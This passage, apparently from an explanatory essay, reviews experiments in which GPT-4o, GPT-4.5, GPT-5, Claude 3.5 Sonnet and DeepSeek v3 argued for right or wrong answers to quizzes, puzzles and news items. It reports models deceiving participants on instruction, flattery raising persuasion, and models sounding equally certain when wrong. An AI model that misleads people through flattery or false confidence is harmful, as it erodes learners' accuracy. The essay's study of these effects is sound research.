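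This result also helps explain why GPT-4o was about equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories. Those experiments included only people who were unsure about their theory, and the curve predicts almost no truth advantage for such listeners.

Beginners are in the same position because they are often unsure and have little knowledge to check a wrong explanation against. How much this harms them depends on the tutor. The next table applies the curve to learners whose tutor disagrees with them.

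| Tutor is right in | Learner with confidence of 50 ends up right | Learner with confidence of 90 ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 disagreements | 70% | 70% |
| 5 of 10 disagreements | 51% | 59% |
| 2 of 10 disagreements | 31% | 47% |

An unsure learner accepts nearly everything the tutor says. With a good tutor, the unsure learner does as well as a confident one, because the tutor is nearly always right. As the tutor gets worse, the unsure learner's accuracy falls more than the confident learner's. A beginner's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the tutor's, which beginners are the least able to judge.

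Applying the findings about unsure people to beginners is an inference. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder for the AI to persuade, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments had few real experts. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. When the AI's opening message included flattery, the odds of successful persuasion were about 2.5 times as high. The experiments did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause, but a tutor that praises every attempt would be flattering learners constantly.

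Talking to the adviser seems to matter too. In the third experiment, some students received only a hint, one sentence naming an answer without reasons. Over the first four puzzles, in the groups without feedback, these students accepted 25% of the true hints that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones. In conversation, the AI persuaded 81% of students when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. Explanations made the adviser more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, but they also gave students reasoning they could check. On this evidence, a tutor that explains its reasoning is probably safer than one that only gives answers, at least for students who know enough to follow the explanation.

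The curve may overstate how well confident learners can protect themselves, partly because GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded. On the sourdough puzzle, it did so 54% of the time when its task was to defend the wrong answer. Without the conversations where the model conceded, the overall truth advantage just misses significance (p = .053), although its link with confidence gets stronger. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because Jones and colleagues had dropped the puzzles that caused the most trouble. A newer model that follows its instructions more strictly may give the learner fewer chances to notice that it is wrong.

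These experiments also differ from ordinary tutoring because the models were lying when they argued for wrong answers. The true answer was the one the model would normally have given, so it may have argued better for the truth just because it was defending its own answer. An ordinary tutor that makes a mistake gives the wrong answer as its own. If models argue best for whatever they would say anyway, a sincere mistake could be more convincing than the lies in these experiments.

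### Right and wrong advice in a paid quiz

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,242 Americans using easier questions, in a ten-question quiz of trivia, trick questions and short-term forecasts. Some quiz takers answered alone, and others chatted about each question with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. To motivate participants, the researchers paid the most successful human persuaders and the most accurate quiz takers a £10 bonus on top of £5 for taking part.

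| Persuader | Quiz takers right after right advice | Quiz takers right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who answered alone were right 70.2% of the time. Compared with that baseline, Claude helped more than the human persuaders when it argued for the right answer and did more harm when it argued for the wrong one. Each wrong answer lowered the quiz taker's chance of a bonus. Everyone with a persuader received both kinds of advice during the quiz, so accuracy shows the effect of each kind more clearly than total earnings could.

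Claude's wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and its right advice raised it by only 12.2, but people were already right 70% of the time, so wrong advice could change far more answers than right advice could. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 / 29.8) and turned about 22% of those that would have been right into wrong ones (15.1 / 70.2). For the human persuaders, these figures were about 26% and 11%. These are net figures, but they suggest that both Claude and the humans were clearly more persuasive when they were right, which fits the finding that people who know something about a question can resist false answers to it.

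The same numbers give a rough idea of how accurate an adviser has to be before it helps. If Claude is right about a share p of the questions, its average effect on accuracy is

12.2 × p − 15.1 × (1 − p),

which is positive when p is above about 55%. People scored 70% alone, so even an adviser somewhat less accurate than its user could have helped, because users kept many of their own right answers. This assumes that people respond to each piece of advice in the same way however often the adviser is wrong.

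A second experiment with 559 people used DeepSeek v3, also now outdated, and replaced the forecasts with questions about money and conspiracy theories. Right advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points and wrong advice lowered it by 17.5. DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders had, but was not clearly better at leading people to the right answer. The comparison with humans is weaker because they came from the earlier experiment.

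Claude may have persuaded people partly by sounding certain. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. But this is only a correlation, and DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude yet was less persuasive overall. Learners face a practical difficulty because a model can sound equally certain when it is wrong.

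### Getting wiser during the quiz

Unlike the students without feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments, the quiz takers became more resistant. Claude started about 13 points more persuasive than the humans and lost about one point of that lead with each question. Nearly all of the decline was in how often people followed its wrong advice, which fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points over the quiz. They followed its right advice almost as often at the end as at the beginning. General distrust would have made them follow both kinds of advice less, so people seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad.

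After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude's advice less often, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Part of the drop may be because knowledgeable or stubborn people had this experience more often. However, people with human persuaders showed no such drop, which makes stubbornness a less likely explanation.

The two studies probably disagree because the quiz takers could catch some of the errors themselves. They knew the answers to most of the questions, whereas Jones and colleagues' puzzles were hard and the design hid the usual clue to an adviser's quality. The quiz takers could also win money by being right, and they had ten conversations instead of five. If this explanation is correct, learners can detect an unreliable tutor when it also talks about things they already know. A tutor that is reliable on familiar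 material but wrong about new material would be much harder to catch, especially for beginners, who know the least to check it against.

### When the AI is no longer there

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month to see whether talking with an AI would teach them to recognise fake news on their own. In three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, and then discussed them with GPT-4o, which searched the web for evidence and tried to persuade people who had judged wrongly. Participants then judged new items alone.

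People were 21% more accurate with the AI's help. When they judged new items alone right after the conversations, they did 15.3% worse in week 4 than at the start. The decline was largest for fake items.

Participants in Rani and colleagues' study evidently didn't learn much, but it is less clear that they lost a skill they had before. Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run, but when they tested people alone before each session's conversations, scores didn't change significantly over the month. Scores after the conversations may have fallen because people were tired or less attentive by the end of a session, especially the third. Everyone in the study used the AI, so we can't tell how much scores would have fallen without it. Each person also judged only four new items alone after the conversations, so one mistake changed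 their score by 25 points.

The lack of learning is still striking because the advice was good. Rani and colleagues had removed the six news items that their system classified wrongly. But the system was meant to change a belief about one item, as in the conspiracy experiments, and had no instructions to teach a method. Someone who learns that a photograph is fake because a web search found no such event hasn't learned what to look for in the next photograph. A tutor that asked people to find the evidence themselves might teach them more, but it would probably correct fewer beliefs immediately.

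### From puzzles to a course

Jones and colleagues' first three experiments used psychology students at a single American university, and the fourth used American adults on Prolific. Nobody earned more by getting the puzzles right, and the average conversation in the first experiment lasted just over a minute. People with an exam to pass would probably think harder about what a tutor told them.

A school course also differs from a set of unrelated puzzles because its topics build on one another. A false explanation one week may contradict something the student learns the next, and students can check the AI's explanations against textbooks, classmates and teachers. But an early mistake can also lead to later ones, and an explanation that repeats a student's misunderstanding of a rule will make sense to that student.

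Feedback in a course usually falls between the immediate answers and the complete silence of these experiments. Homework may come back a week later with a single grade for several questions, and students may blame themselves for a mistake that came from the tutor. Mathematics exercises with answers at the back of the book are close to the feedback condition. An essay on the causes of a war is closer to the no-feedback condition, because a teacher may comment on the argument but miss a factual error.

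These experiments suggest a simple precaution: let students check an answer soon after the tutor has explained it. A course could test this by planting a known number of errors in the tutor's explanations and asking students to mark the ones they doubt. Some students, chosen at random, would then see a worked solution straight away, and the rest would see it at the end of the week. If the first group became better at spotting errors in later topics, feedback would have taught them to judge the tutor as well as the exercise. The teacher would have to correct every planted error before the exam.
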